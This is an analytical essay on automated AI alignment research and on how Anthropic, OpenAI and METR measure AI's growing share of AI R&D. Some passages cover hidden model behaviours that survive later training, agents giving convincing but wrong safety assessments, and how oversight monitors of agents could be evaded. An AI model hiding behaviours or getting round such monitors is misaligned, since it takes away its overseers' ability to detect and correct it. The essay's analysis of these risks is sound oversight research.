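Human ideas didn't help the AARs as starting points either. In 30 runs that began from a human idea, the AARs did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. This seems to conflict with the April results, in which different starting suggestions helped a great deal. One possible reason is that the August agents began with a thorough survey of published research, so they already had a wide choice of human ideas.

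### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In these experiments a strong model improved much weaker ones, but if AI agents are to align their successors, they will have to improve models stronger than themselves. Chen and colleagues therefore gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, and Opus 4.8 scores 158.

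Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten failures at once, and it could create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap on a Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%.

That is a striking result for so little data, but Sonnet 5 was optimising the same audit that produced the final score, so the 65% doesn't come from an independent test. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the two models are close in capability. In its summary, Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but that procedure has to handle far more than ten behaviours. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive the further reinforcement learning on other tasks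 that a developer would normally want to do.

### Losses the capability check could miss

Training a model to refuse everything would make it safe but useless. To rule out such fixes, the August study tested every model on 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 mathematics problems and 200 prompts with precise instructions, such as a required format. It rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests was entirely below the original model's.

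With 200 prompts, the intervals are wide. If the original model follows the instructions in 80% of prompts, its interval runs from about 74% to 86%. If the trained model follows them in 70%, its interval runs from about 64% to 76%. The two overlap, so the method passes even though the model now fails ten more prompts in every hundred. Chen and colleagues estimate that the check misses drops smaller than about 11 to 13 percentage points.

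Instruction-following fell on all ten failures. On five of them (prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination), it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop alone is small enough to be noise, which is why the methods passed. But if training had no real effect, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and all ten would fall only about one time in a thousand. The tests reuse the same prompts and some of the same models, so the true chance is higher, but a real loss is still a much more likely explanation than noise. A paired comparison of the two models' results on each prompt would probably have detected smaller losses.

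The results of the other two tests are less concerning. General knowledge scores held steady or improved in eight of ten cases and mathematics scores in seven, though the fix for reward hacking lowered the mathematics score by ten points.

Anthropic's summary says that Claude found fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities", which is more than these figures support. The report's appendix says more carefully that the check rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't establish that capability is unchanged. The loss of capability is an example of the alignment tax. A company might decide that a model that deceives people less is worth this loss, but it should know about the loss when it decides.

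### What changes if someone swaps the benchmark

The fixes would therefore do little to help a rival build a more capable model, but the system that found them could help more. Anthropic released the code for both studies. The April release contained the agent, the datasets and the existing methods that the agents had to beat, according to SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*. The August release contained the research loop and the benchmarks. Some of these parts would be more useful than others for capability research if a user replaced the safety benchmark with a capability one.

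| What Anthropic published | Would it serve capability research? |
|---|---|
| The research loop and agents | Yes, almost unchanged. The agents try to raise a score, whatever it measures. |
| Advice on running the agents, such as varying their starting points and avoiding fixed workflows | Yes. None of it depends on the subject. |
| Safeguards for the scoring, such as hidden test data and code review | Yes. Capability researchers also need scores they can trust. |
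| Weak-to-strong datasets and methods | Partly. Learning from imperfect labels is useful wherever good labels are scarce, but the one production test found no clear gain. |
| Benchmarks for the ten failures | Very little, though they could help a company make a product fit for release sooner. |
| Descriptions of the fixes | Very little, since they tended to cost some instruction-following. |
| The results and costs | They teach no method but show that the approach is worth paying for. |

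The swap would be particularly easy with the August system, because its evaluator already runs three capability tests on every model. A user would mainly have to make the mathematics test a target instead of a check. They could also remove the rule against copying a stronger model, since such copying often makes capability gains easier.

Neither study tried this, so the table is a judgement about the design. The system would also be of limited use to a rival, because it trains small models for half an hour, while much of the progress at the frontier comes from training runs that last weeks and use very large bodies of code. A rival would have to find ideas on small models and hope they worked on large ones. The April agents' method didn't work on Sonnet 4, and a capability method could fail in the same way.

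### What was already public

A month before Anthropic's first release, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, published a system called AutoResearch. It gave a coding agent the training code for a small language model and the task of making training faster. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together they sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%.

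An analyst quoted by Kahn identified three parts in the loop: a file the agent can change, a single score it can test, and a fixed time limit for each experiment. Anthropic's August system has the same basic parts, with more agents and better safeguards. Karpathy's agent worked alone, but he wrote publicly that the next step was for many agents to collaborate, and he expected every frontier developer to do this. He also wrote that a swarm of agents could work on any measure that was reasonably efficient to evaluate.

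Other people soon changed the measure. Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the online shopping company Shopify, ran AutoResearch overnight on one of his company's models and reported a 19% improvement after 37 experiments. Willison (2026) describes how Lütke then used a variant to make Liquid, Shopify's software for building web pages from templates, 53% faster. This is good evidence, independent of Anthropic's release, that the loop still works when the measure is changed.

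The idea was also older than AutoResearch. Google, Microsoft and others had for years run automated searches for better model designs, called AutoML. Those systems mostly relied on random or evolutionary changes, while an agent can read papers, write any code and learn from failed experiments. Karpathy called one of the older methods useless by comparison.

The spillover from Anthropic's code therefore looks small. Frontier developers already had capable coding agents, a public example of the loop and staff who could build a better version in a few weeks at most. The release probably saved more time for small groups, including university safety teams and start-ups that want to train better models.

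For a safety team, the savings could be large. Five AARs running for the full 48 hours at $4 an hour would cost $960 in model fees for one alignment failure. A university group that could never afford to train a frontier model could afford that. There is little evidence yet of how many groups have used the system. SourcePulse counted 279 stars (bookmarks by interested programmers) on the April code after three months, but people can star code without using it. Publishing the code was probably reasonable, mainly because keeping it secret would have withheld so little from rivals.

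### How the studies became news about self-improvement

The signal effect may have been larger than the spillover. TechCrunch's *An Anthropic researcher just gave us a peek at self-improving AI* (2026) presented the August study as an early look at AI models training other AI models, which many new AI companies hope to achieve. In France, Begeek's *Anthropic confie la recherche sur l’IA à… une IA* (2026) also said the study revived the prospect of AI contributing to its own improvement, but that the system still depended on good benchmarks.

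Anthropic encouraged this reading. In its August summary, which begins "As AI begins to build itself", Anthropic argues that safety research will have to be automated to keep pace. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had reported that the company saw "early signs" of AI speeding up its own development. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which includes figures on how much of the company's work AI does, is more guarded, saying that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, has not arrived and is not inevitable.

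The studies show something much more limited. In most of the experiments, a strong model adjusted the behaviour of weaker ones that had played no part in building it. Kahn made the same point about AutoResearch, whose agent improved a far smaller model and not itself. The experiment with Sonnet 5 comes closest, because it helped to train a more capable model, Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 only wrote training data to change ten behaviours. It didn't make Opus 4.8 more capable, and people had already built the model, the audit and the training system.

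An investor who read only the headlines could easily have missed this. Probably few investors changed their plans, since AutoResearch and Clark's forecast had already made the idea familiar. A safety paper can still add to enthusiasm for automated AI research when its publisher presents it as part of AI building itself.

### Does automation favour safety?

Wen and colleagues write that alignment has far more promising research directions than researchers to pursue them. If agents can take over the well-defined problems, people can spend their time on the vaguer ones. Anthropic also argues that agents may not need good research judgement if they can try a great many ideas cheaply. An agent could stumble on a solution that an experienced researcher would have reached by intuition, or succeed in a direction that the researcher would have abandoned.

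*Takes on automating alignment* adds that researchers can devise a score for many alignment problems with a little effort. Someone studying how to filter harmful text from training data, for example, could measure how much misbehaviour a filter prevents for each document it removes. The post suggests that people underestimate how much research would fit this form, because agents have only recently become good at this kind of work.

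These are good reasons to automate safety research, but they don't establish that automation favours safety, because capability researchers can use the same agents. The percentage by which each side speeds up depends on how much of its work the agents can do.

Suppose agents work five times as fast as people on any task with a clear score. If 40% of alignment work has such a score, a 100-day alignment project would take 68 days, making alignment research 47% faster. If 70% of capability work has one, a 100-day capability project would take 44 days, making capability research 127% faster. Even infinitely fast agents could not bring the alignment project below 60 days.

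The result changes if capability researchers spend much of their time waiting for large training runs. If agents can speed up only 30 of their 100 days, the project takes 76 days and capability research is 32% faster. Automation would then favour safety. These shares are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. People who disagree about automation may be assuming different shares.

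There are reasons to think alignment has the smaller share. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) distinguishes "crisp" research tasks, which have clear standards of success, from "fuzzy" ones, which don't. Capability researchers can usually train a model, test it on a benchmark, change the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model will misbehave when it has the power to cause serious harm, but they can't safely test this directly. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far the results apply to that situation.

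Chen and colleagues have a related worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, "where feedback is easier to obtain". Their system could test hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train and could be scored quickly on benchmarks, but some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. One agent can fit 48 half-hour training runs into a day. If each test took two days, the same 48 ideas would need 96 days. Rare failures would take even longer to rule out, because a tester needs about 3,000 runs without seeing a failure to be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than one run in 1,000.

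Capability research has slow experiments too, particularly as companies train models for longer tasks. But it is easier for a developer to check whether a long programming task produced working software than to confirm that the model did nothing harmful along the way and would do nothing harmful next time.

Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which experiments will succeed, so that AARs run only the most promising ones. This would help with slow alignment tests, but it would help at least as much with expensive capability experiments, so publishing it would need a separate decision. Their proposal for turning a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test looks more clearly useful for safety.

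Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute raise a problem that speed doesn't solve. They imagine a developer using each generation of agents to help judge whether the next is safe. Even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone, they may produce a convincing safety assessment that is wrong. People systematically misjudge some of the necessary tasks, so they can't reliably train the agents to do those tasks well or notice when the agents have done them badly.

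Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to find. Training rewards an agent for work people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones people overlook. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, or use arguments that no person can follow. And they can produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.

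Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose ten studies indicate that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on the same assumption, and it has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that all ten mislead is 20%. Agents with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions, and a reader may not notice. In most sciences later results would expose the mistake, but here the developer might already have deployed a dangerous model by then.

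The August study avoids much of this by using benchmarks to judge which methods work. Chen and colleagues give that as a reason for choosing these problems, and limit their conclusions to failures that people can already measure. People still had to decide which benchmarks were good enough, partly by reading about 25 examples and 25 answers from each. Both AAR studies therefore leave test design to people, and Wen and colleagues expect it to become the main bottleneck in alignment research. The evaluations that agents designed for METR suggest that agents are not yet much help with this work.

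*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* provides some early evidence from outside Anthropic. It describes three projects at Arcadia Impact, which gave teams of four to six Claude agents about 16 hours for a typical run. On the most open-ended task, writing an evidence-based article for an AI judge to score, about 150 submissions left the article almost unchanged. In the most successful project, the score accidentally reached its maximum immediately, so the agents had to invent harder tests. They used these tests to find a way to give a model a hidden behaviour that later training didn't remove.

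That success is a counterexample to the idea that agents can work only when they have a numerical score to raise. However, the agents' descriptions of their work became very hard to understand as the projects went on, so the researchers had trouble checking the work. By contrast, Wen and colleagues could still understand their agents' ideas in April, and checking those ideas took them far less time than inventing them would have. Three projects are too few to say which experience is more typical.

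For now, the evidence supports using agents on alignment problems that people know how to measure, but not the broader claim that automation favours safety. This is because the problems people don't know how to measure include the ones a developer most needs to solve before trusting a much more capable model.

Anthropic hopes that weak-to-strong supervision will eventually help with those problems too. If a strong model can learn well from a weak teacher, people whose own judgements of fuzzy research are unreliable might still be able to train agents to judge it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers would need to confirm that the training had worked, which is difficult when nobody can mark the final answers. The methods would also have to work on frontier models, but the only method that Wen and colleagues tried on them gained half a point.

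## Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does

The AAR studies tested agents on problems Anthropic had prepared, so they did not show how much of the company's everyday research was being done by agents. Anthropic published some figures on this in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026 and a second set in September. Neither publication includes code or a training method, so any help they gave rivals came mainly through the signal effect, by showing that handing research to AI is worthwhile.

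### Code written by Claude

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic counted the merged lines that it could trace to Claude. The result is probably a little low, because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and some of the other lines come from programs that generate code automatically. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but they were also counting scripts and experimental code.

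Neither percentage shows who did the thinking. If an engineer decides what to build, explains it to Claude and rejects its first three attempts, every line of the result still counts as Claude's.

Anthropic also reported that the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since a program with twice as many lines isn't twice as useful. The baseline is also unclear. Anthropic compares 2026 with 2021–2025 in the report's opening, but with 2024 alone in the main text. Output per engineer was flat until 2024 and rose during 2025, so the increase can't be exactly eightfold over both baselines. For example, if output in 2025 averaged twice the 2024 level, an eightfold increase over 2024 would be a 6.7-fold increase over the 2021–2025 average.

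Even a real eightfold gain in writing code would speed up research much less. If writing code takes up half of an engineer's time, the engineer becomes only 1.8 times as fast overall. Anthropic acknowledges this limit and has already run into it, because people now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Automated review may help. Anthropic tested its own automated reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

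### Staff estimates and tests of judgement

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with what they would have produced on the same projects without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Employees who no longer write code themselves can only guess how fast they would be without AI, and one whom Anthropic quotes had not written any for about five months.

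Some of the most impressive examples are work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer supervising it estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because it would not have spent that long on them.

Anthropic also measured how often Claude Code finished a task without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions. Part of the increase could come from employees learning which tasks to give Claude Code, and Anthropic warns that changes in workload can affect the rate in the short term.

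A test that Anthropic repeats for every new model avoids that problem because the task stays the same. Claude has to speed up code that trains a small AI model, and the code must still pass the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

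An hour-long run would take about 20 minutes after Opus 4's changes and just over a minute after Mythos Preview's. This comparison is probably the most reliable of the June figures. But the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code is, so Anthropic warns against treating it as a speedup in real training. Karpathy's AutoResearch, working on different code, sped up the training of its larger model by only 11%. The test also has a clear goal and an automatic score, so it leaves out the parts of research that are hardest for agents.

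To test how well Claude chooses the next step in research, Anthropic looked at 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher took the work in the wrong direction. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The judge preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

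These were moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so even a fairly ordinary suggestion might have won. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If researchers chose badly in one decision out of five, a model that won 64% of the bad moments and 20% of the good ones would win about 29% overall. It would win more than half only if researchers chose badly in over two-thirds of their decisions. Anthropic accepts that this is not a like-for-like comparison with people, and uses it to compare models with each other. The improvement is some evidence that Claude's judgement is getting better, although the 64% is based on 129 moments and has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

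### The September measurements

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* came out on September 17. It proposes three measurements that any frontier developer could publish, and gives Anthropic's own values for each. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a detailed summary on a Korean machine-learning forum, lists what outsiders would need in order to check them:

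| Measurement | Anthropic's values | What outsiders would need |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI research AI does | August 2026: AI leads 26% of the work, collaborates on or leads more than 90%, and does none fully alone | A common method, and a check on the AI judge by a third party or another company's model |
| Oversight of agents | August 2026: monitors cover 100% of agents' actions and block 0.002%; people review about 50 cases a week | The share of known misbehaviour that monitors catch, and independent attempts to get past them |
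| Use of computing power | July 13–20, 2026: safety gets 6% of the computing for AI research, and 12% of the computing for the AI-led part | Definitions of the categories, and a repeat of the classification on a random sample |

The first measurement uses Epoch AI's automation scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (fully autonomous). At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), less than 1% of the work was at this level in February. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, including 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude judge assigned the levels.

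An increase from under 1% to 26% in six months is striking, but the threshold may exaggerate it. If most work was already just below AL4 in the spring, a modest improvement in the agents could have moved a lot of it above the threshold. The 26% also depends on how much weight each task gets. If each of the 378 detailed categories counted equally, AI would lead about 98 of them, and a routine bug fix could count as much as choosing what the next model should learn. Using Claude to grade Claude's contribution is another source of error, which a judge from another company could help reduce.

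About 30,000 agents were running at once on Anthropic's most used internal platform. In August they made more than a billion decisions, and monitors that check actions before they happen blocked over 20,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. Other monitors examine completed work and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. The 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000, go to a person.

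杨 points out in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* that the share of decisions that monitors block is not the share that are dangerous. Suppose all 20,000 blocked actions were dangerous. If the monitors catch 90% of dangerous actions, they missed about 2,200 that month, but if they catch only half, they missed 20,000. Outsiders therefore need to know the detection rate as well as the number of blocked actions. A company can estimate that rate by planting known misbehaviour and counting how much of it the monitors find.

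Safety's 6% share of computing could support much more than 6% of the staff because, as IT之家 notes, safety research usually needs less computing than training frontier models. The figure covers a single week and depends on what counts as safety. Training that makes a model both more honest and more useful, for example, could be counted either way.

Safety's 12% share of AI-led computing bears on whether automation favours safety. Suppose Anthropic used 1,000 units of computing on AI research that week and AI led the work on 300 of them. Safety research would then have used 60 units, and AI would have led 36 of those, or 60%. AI would have led 264 of the other 940 units, or 28%. The 300 is invented, but whatever the true number, the published shares imply that AI leads slightly more than twice as large a share of safety computing as of the rest.

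This is one of the few pieces of data on how automation differs between the two kinds of research, and it suggests that AI does a larger share of safety research than of capability research. The evidence is weak, though, because capability research includes very large training runs. If people lead those, AI's share of the computing will look small even if agents do most of the other work.

### OpenAI's disclosure

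OpenAI published the figures on agent-workdays and spending in *Research acceleration*, eleven days before Anthropic's September post. It also said it had met its goal, announced in autumn 2025, of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

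Some of OpenAI's evidence is harder to inflate than a staff survey. Researchers now post fewer requests for technical help in one of its main internal support channels, and as far as OpenAI knows, the requests haven't moved to another channel staffed by people. Several teams saw fewer visitors at the sessions where they help colleagues fix experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This suggests that agents are solving problems that colleagues used to help with, though it doesn't show how good the agents' answers are.

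Other figures are more ambiguous. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI had also acquired much more computing power since 2025. High-level planning made up very little of the text that agents produced. That fits OpenAI's statement that people still set research priorities, but decisions take few words to write down, so the share would be small even if agents made many of them.

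OpenAI warned that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its figures, since the tasks that agents can't do become the bottleneck. The two companies' figures are also hard to compare. OpenAI counted agents' running time, while Anthropic graded how much of each task AI led. OpenAI used Epoch AI's list of research tasks, and Anthropic used Epoch AI's levels of automation. If each company published figures using both classifications, readers could see which tasks AI leads at one company and not at the other.

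### What a rival could learn

A rival could learn very little from these publications about how to train a better model. Anthropic described its speed test but did not publish the changes Claude made, and OpenAI reported that researchers were running more experiments but did not explain what they were testing. A rival trying to copy their progress would still have to build good agents and find its own ideas.

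Another company could still learn where agents are worth using. OpenAI reported that they are especially good at fixing problems with research infrastructure, and Anthropic reported that automated review catches bugs its engineers missed. A manager there might reasonably try those two uses first.

The spending figures are even more useful to rivals. At customer prices, the median OpenAI researcher's agent use comes to about $150,000 over 250 working days. For the tenth of researchers who use agents most, the figure is at least $1.75 million. A rival that allows its researchers $50 a day would learn that it may be spending far too little. OpenAI runs its own models, so its actual costs could be well below those prices, but a rival's finance department might still find the comparison persuasive.

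The oversight and safety figures are a much weaker signal, since they don't show that automation is worthwhile. They are also among the most useful to a government that wants to know whether anyone is checking what the agents do. Yet a company that publishes both kinds of figure together can't choose which one people remember. Park, IT之家, 杨 and Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, all put the 26% but not the 6% in their headlines.

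### How the figures changed as they spread

The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, used the leaders' estimate instead of the measured 80%. The State of AI, a small news site, found that the 90% figure had been misreported before. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Marc Benioff of Salesforce that AI had reached 90% at Anthropic, then moments later limited the claim to some teams. Most coverage left out the correction. The site also found that a viral account of Anthropic's progress attributed a quotation about "agent architects" to Daniela Amodei, the company's president, without a source.

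The summary of Kahn's article in *Fortune* similarly misreports OpenAI's figures, stating that agents now do three days' work for every day a human researcher does. OpenAI had measured how long the agents ran, not how much they accomplished. On September 18, *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) covered disclosures from two leading developers. Its headline went well beyond Anthropic's data, in which AI did none of the measured research fully alone.

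An investor or official who saw only these versions would think automation was further along than the companies had claimed. This makes the signal effect larger and less accurate, which is the danger Emery-Xu and colleagues saw in hype. The companies can't control other people's headlines, but they do choose their own titles, and *When AI builds itself* suggests the stronger claim even though the text explains that AI can't yet build itself.

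### Who acted on them

Anthropic's figures could have sped up capability by persuading rivals to automate sooner, but they probably made little difference to OpenAI, which could already see its own agents doing more of its research. OpenAI had set its goal of an automated research intern in autumn 2025, months before Anthropic's June report. Use of its agents had been growing since January, and the models had improved in the meantime, so the fact that agents began to put in more hours than researchers only after the start of June is weak evidence that OpenAI was responding to the report.

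The figures could matter more to companies further behind, or to investors deciding whether to fund those companies. No rival or investor appears to have said publicly that the figures led them to spend more. This is only weak evidence that the figures had no effect, because people rarely attribute an investment to a single report, and any extra spending could take a year or more to affect new models.

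Disclosure may have spread from one company to another. Members of OpenAI's team introduced their post on a forum by sharing a colleague's public request that other AI companies release similar data. OpenAI also wants the law to require frontier developers to track publicly how close they are to recursive self-improvement. Anthropic published its measurements within two weeks, although a project that sorted 15,000 tasks must have begun earlier. The timing doesn't show that either company was responding to the other, but each would now find it harder to stop publishing.

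Governments have been slower to respond visibly, and most activity so far consists of proposals. IFP, an American policy institute, proposes setting thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move resources into safety research or new uses of existing models. Enforcing such a threshold would require figures like these. According to Park, 1,386 employees of frontier companies have signed a statement asking the American government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. The statement, which Clark reproduced in full, warns of "a real risk" that capability will outrun people's ability to understand or control it.

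The debate has also drawn on sources other than the companies' own accounts. In October, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) covered a report on how companies are trying to build self-improving AI, and *TIME* described the report as a "rare look". The description supports the case for more disclosure, since outside information on this work was still scarce enough to be news even after the June and September figures.

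### Marketing, thin data or useful warning

Some readers saw OpenAI's post as publicity. Willison joked that recursive self-improvement (RSI) seemed to be OpenAI's "new AGI", referring to the artificial general intelligence the company has long promised, and noted that the post didn't even spell out RSI. One forum reader thought the opening sentence was so obviously meant to win approval that they closed the article twice before finishing it.

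The figures can be informative even if they also serve as marketing. Suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic and OpenAI both sell coding agents and benefit when people believe that their own researchers rely on them. But a pure advertisement would probably leave out the warnings that came with these figures. Anthropic wrote that its eightfold increase was an overstatement and reported that its models lost about 80% of the comparisons in which the researcher had chosen well. OpenAI disclosed how often its agents still needed human help.

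A second complaint is that the data are too limited. The same forum reader thought OpenAI's post offered little to people who already followed the subject and was too technical for those who didn't. Another couldn't see why two graphs of success rates disagreed. An OpenAI employee explained that one showed individual months and the other an average from January to July, based on a random 2% of conversations. But nobody outside OpenAI can draw another sample to check the result, and outsiders can't check Anthropic's survey, AI judges or task list either.

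People who worry about a race have a more serious objection, and some of them work at the companies. An OpenAI employee who had joined the week before and described being cautious about acceleration asked readers which graphs had done more harm than good. They also hoped AI safety organisations would publish similar data, so that people could see whether safety or capability was speeding up more. That comparison would do more to settle the matter than anything either company has published, because it would help to estimate both *a* and *b*.

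In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, publishing capabilities is most dangerous when competitors discover that they are close. Two disclosures eleven days apart, both describing a rapid shift towards agents, could suggest that the two companies are close. However, the measurements differ too much to show which company is ahead or by how much. The disclosures may therefore raise the general expectation that automation works without encouraging either company to make a final push to overtake the other.

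*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which proposes ways to track this kind of progress, offers a compromise in which companies could give the more sensitive measures only to governments or auditors. It recommends combining several measures, such as how researchers divide their time and how much of the research budget goes to equipment rather than staff, because no single one is reliable. OpenAI's spending per researcher might be one of the sensitive measures, since it is more informative to a rival than to the public. It is harder to decide who should see the detection rate of a company's monitors, because outsiders badly need it but it might also help someone trying to evade the monitors.

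The argument for publishing these figures is that governments can't prepare for changes they don't know about. If AI led less than 1% of Anthropic's research in February and 26% in August, an official still relying on the February figure in August would badly underestimate AI's role. The figures are useful as a warning only if companies repeat the measurements often and in the same way. OpenAI has said that it will continue to publish while refining its methods and protecting proprietary information. Anthropic writes in its research agenda that it wants to share as much as it can of what it sees inside the company.

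Publishing the figures was probably worthwhile. The largest rival had already committed to automating research, so publication likely sped up development only a little, and without the figures outsiders would have had little except forecasts and anecdotes. The benefit also looks small so far, since there is little sign that any government has changed its plans because of them. It would grow if regulators used the figures to set thresholds, and shrink if companies began choosing which figures to publish based on what attracts money.

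Independent checking would make such a choice harder. Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, to verify its safety practices and monitor measurements like these. METR's October assessment was an early test of whether outsiders with such access could also tell the public what they found. Its redactions suggest that the figures companies publish freely may be the least informative.

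## METR's assessment of Anthropic and the evidence that was redacted

Anthropic's figures measure how much of its research AI does, but not whether its models are improving faster as a result. In its assessment of November 5, 2026, METR concluded that they probably are, at about twice the earlier pace. Anthropic removed much of the evidence for that conclusion before publication.

### What METR could see

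METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is based in Berkeley, California. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, all of which have given it access to models free of charge. It also works with the UK AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

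METR called the access Anthropic gave it unprecedented. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic offered, which includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR had to rely on Anthropic's own test scores for those models.

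### About twice as fast, with wide limits

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. How much the models have improved at open-ended work is less certain.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. If scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 19, the ratio is 1.9, and a year now brings as much progress as about 23 months did before.

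| Analysis | Pace compared with March 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it makes the result look more precise than it is. METR thought most of the other assumptions about difficulty fitted the data about equally well. It also suggested that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

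Including unreleased models affected METR's estimate. METR dated each one to when most Anthropic employees could use it. As Mowshowitz points out, someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace. Including the newer internal models makes a lasting acceleration more likely. Outsiders who can test only released models would have trouble detecting this.

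METR's staff had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That is mild evidence that the evaluators weren't looking for a dramatic result.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace at which Anthropic improves its models doubled, AI would have added about 80% of the old pace, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. With the same share, AI would have added about 24% of the old pace if the pace rose to 1.3 times the old one, and about 160% if it tripled.

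METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now they try far more ideas. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, so the 80% is best read as an informed opinion.

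Employees voting with emoji in informal Slack polls said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The two numbers are compatible, because work would go about twice as fast overall if AI made people 12 times faster at 55% of it and no faster at the rest.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). This finding matters more for the future than the current pace does, because the pace might stay at twice the old one or fall back if Anthropic were about to run short of computing power or good ideas. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

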